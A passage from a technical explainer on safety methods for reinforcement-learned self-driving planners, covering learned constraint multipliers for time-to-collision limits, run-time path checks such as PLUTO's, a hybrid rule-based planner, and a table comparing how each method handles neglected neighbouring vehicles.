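new λ = max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

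Suppose the limit is 1%, the step size η is 1, and the policy breaks the TTC limit in 7.5% of scenes, as the best V-Max policy did. Then λ rises by 0.065. If the policy later breaks the TTC limit in 0.5% of scenes, λ falls by 0.005. Ideally, λ settles where the policy just meets the 1% limit. A limit on the rate is easier to justify than a weight because the engineer can compare it with human driving. The recorded drivers in V-Max broke the TTC limit in 0.8% of scenes.

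Once λ has settled, the policy maximises an ordinary reward with a penalty of weight λ. The method finds this weight automatically but doesn't fix the flaws in TTC as a measure, so a policy can still meet a TTC limit by tailgating at matched speed. It also needs reliable estimates of the cost, which take many scenes when violations are rare. If the car can't meet the limit while moving, λ keeps rising until the policy stops driving. The limit applies only on average across the training traffic, so individual drives can still violate it.

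In practice, ending the episode after a crash penalises the agent only by the future reward it loses, though Jaeger and colleagues describe it as a way to impose a hard constraint. This penalty shrinks as the route goes on. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that crashes at the start of a route loses 101 points, but one that crashes with 5% of the route left loses only 6.

### Checks while the car is driving

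A run-time check screens a trained network's output without changing the network. Jaeger and colleagues tested the same planner, PLUTO, with and without such a check. PLUTO's network proposes several paths, and the check simulates and scores them on measures such as collisions, TTC and progress.

| nuPlan score | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 95.8 → 97.9 | 96.7 → 97.1 |
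| TTC | 92.5 → 94.4 | 93.9 → 94.1 |
| Progress | 89.4 → 93.0 | 74.6 → 86.1 |
| Comfort | 96.6 → 91.9 | 95.6 → 91.9 |

The check improved safety and progress but made the ride less comfortable. It also adds computing time. PLUTO with the check takes 237 milliseconds per decision, compared with 14 for CaRL.

Distelzweig and colleagues built a hybrid that lets a rule-based planner drive by default and turns to the self-play policy only when all 15 of the planner's proposals fail. The hybrid then simulates the policy's most likely actions for one second and picks the best. On Val14, it scored 93.1 on TTC and 98.4 on collisions, compared with 62.5 and 91.5 for the self-play policy alone. The rule-based planner alone scored about as well as the hybrid, so most of the gain came from replacing the policy.

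Combining the self-play policy with the rule-based planner was more useful in heavily interactive scenes with rule-based traffic. There the hybrid scored 57 on the paper's benchmark, compared with 45 for the self-play policy alone and 24 for the planner alone. On interPlan, the hybrid was safer than the self-play policy but made less progress, scoring 44 on that measure compared with 70.

Plus (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, says it trains its system by self-play and checks several candidate paths for collisions before the lorry follows one.

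These checks need a forecast of what other road users will do. The hybrid assumes that they keep their velocity, so it misses some of the same hazards as TTC. A check that also runs during training can make collision penalties even rarer by preventing crashes, which leaves the network with less training signal for learning about its neighbours.

### Which kind of neglect each method addresses

The three middle columns correspond to the three reasons why a policy may not respond to a neighbour.

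| Method | Neighbour missing from the input | Neighbour in the input but barely used | Neighbour used, but the risk is worth taking | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC penalty | No | Possibly | Yes, if large enough | A weight and a threshold |
| Wider or better-chosen input | Yes | No | No | More training |
| Simple reward at large scale | No | Possibly | Yes, through lost progress and CaRL's TTC factor | Penalty factors and hundreds of millions of steps |
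| Self-play | No | Yes, with enough training | Only if the collision penalty is large enough | A very fast simulator and varied drivers |
| Better encoder | No | Yes | No | Experiments with different designs |
| Risk map | No, if it uses the same observations | Possibly | No | A formula for risk |
| Predicting neighbours' motion | No | Probably | No | A weight on the prediction error |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | No | Possibly | Yes | A limit and reliable cost estimates |
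| Run-time check | Only if the check has better data | Compensates without changing the network | Yes, if the forecast is right | A forecast, a scoring rule and computing time |
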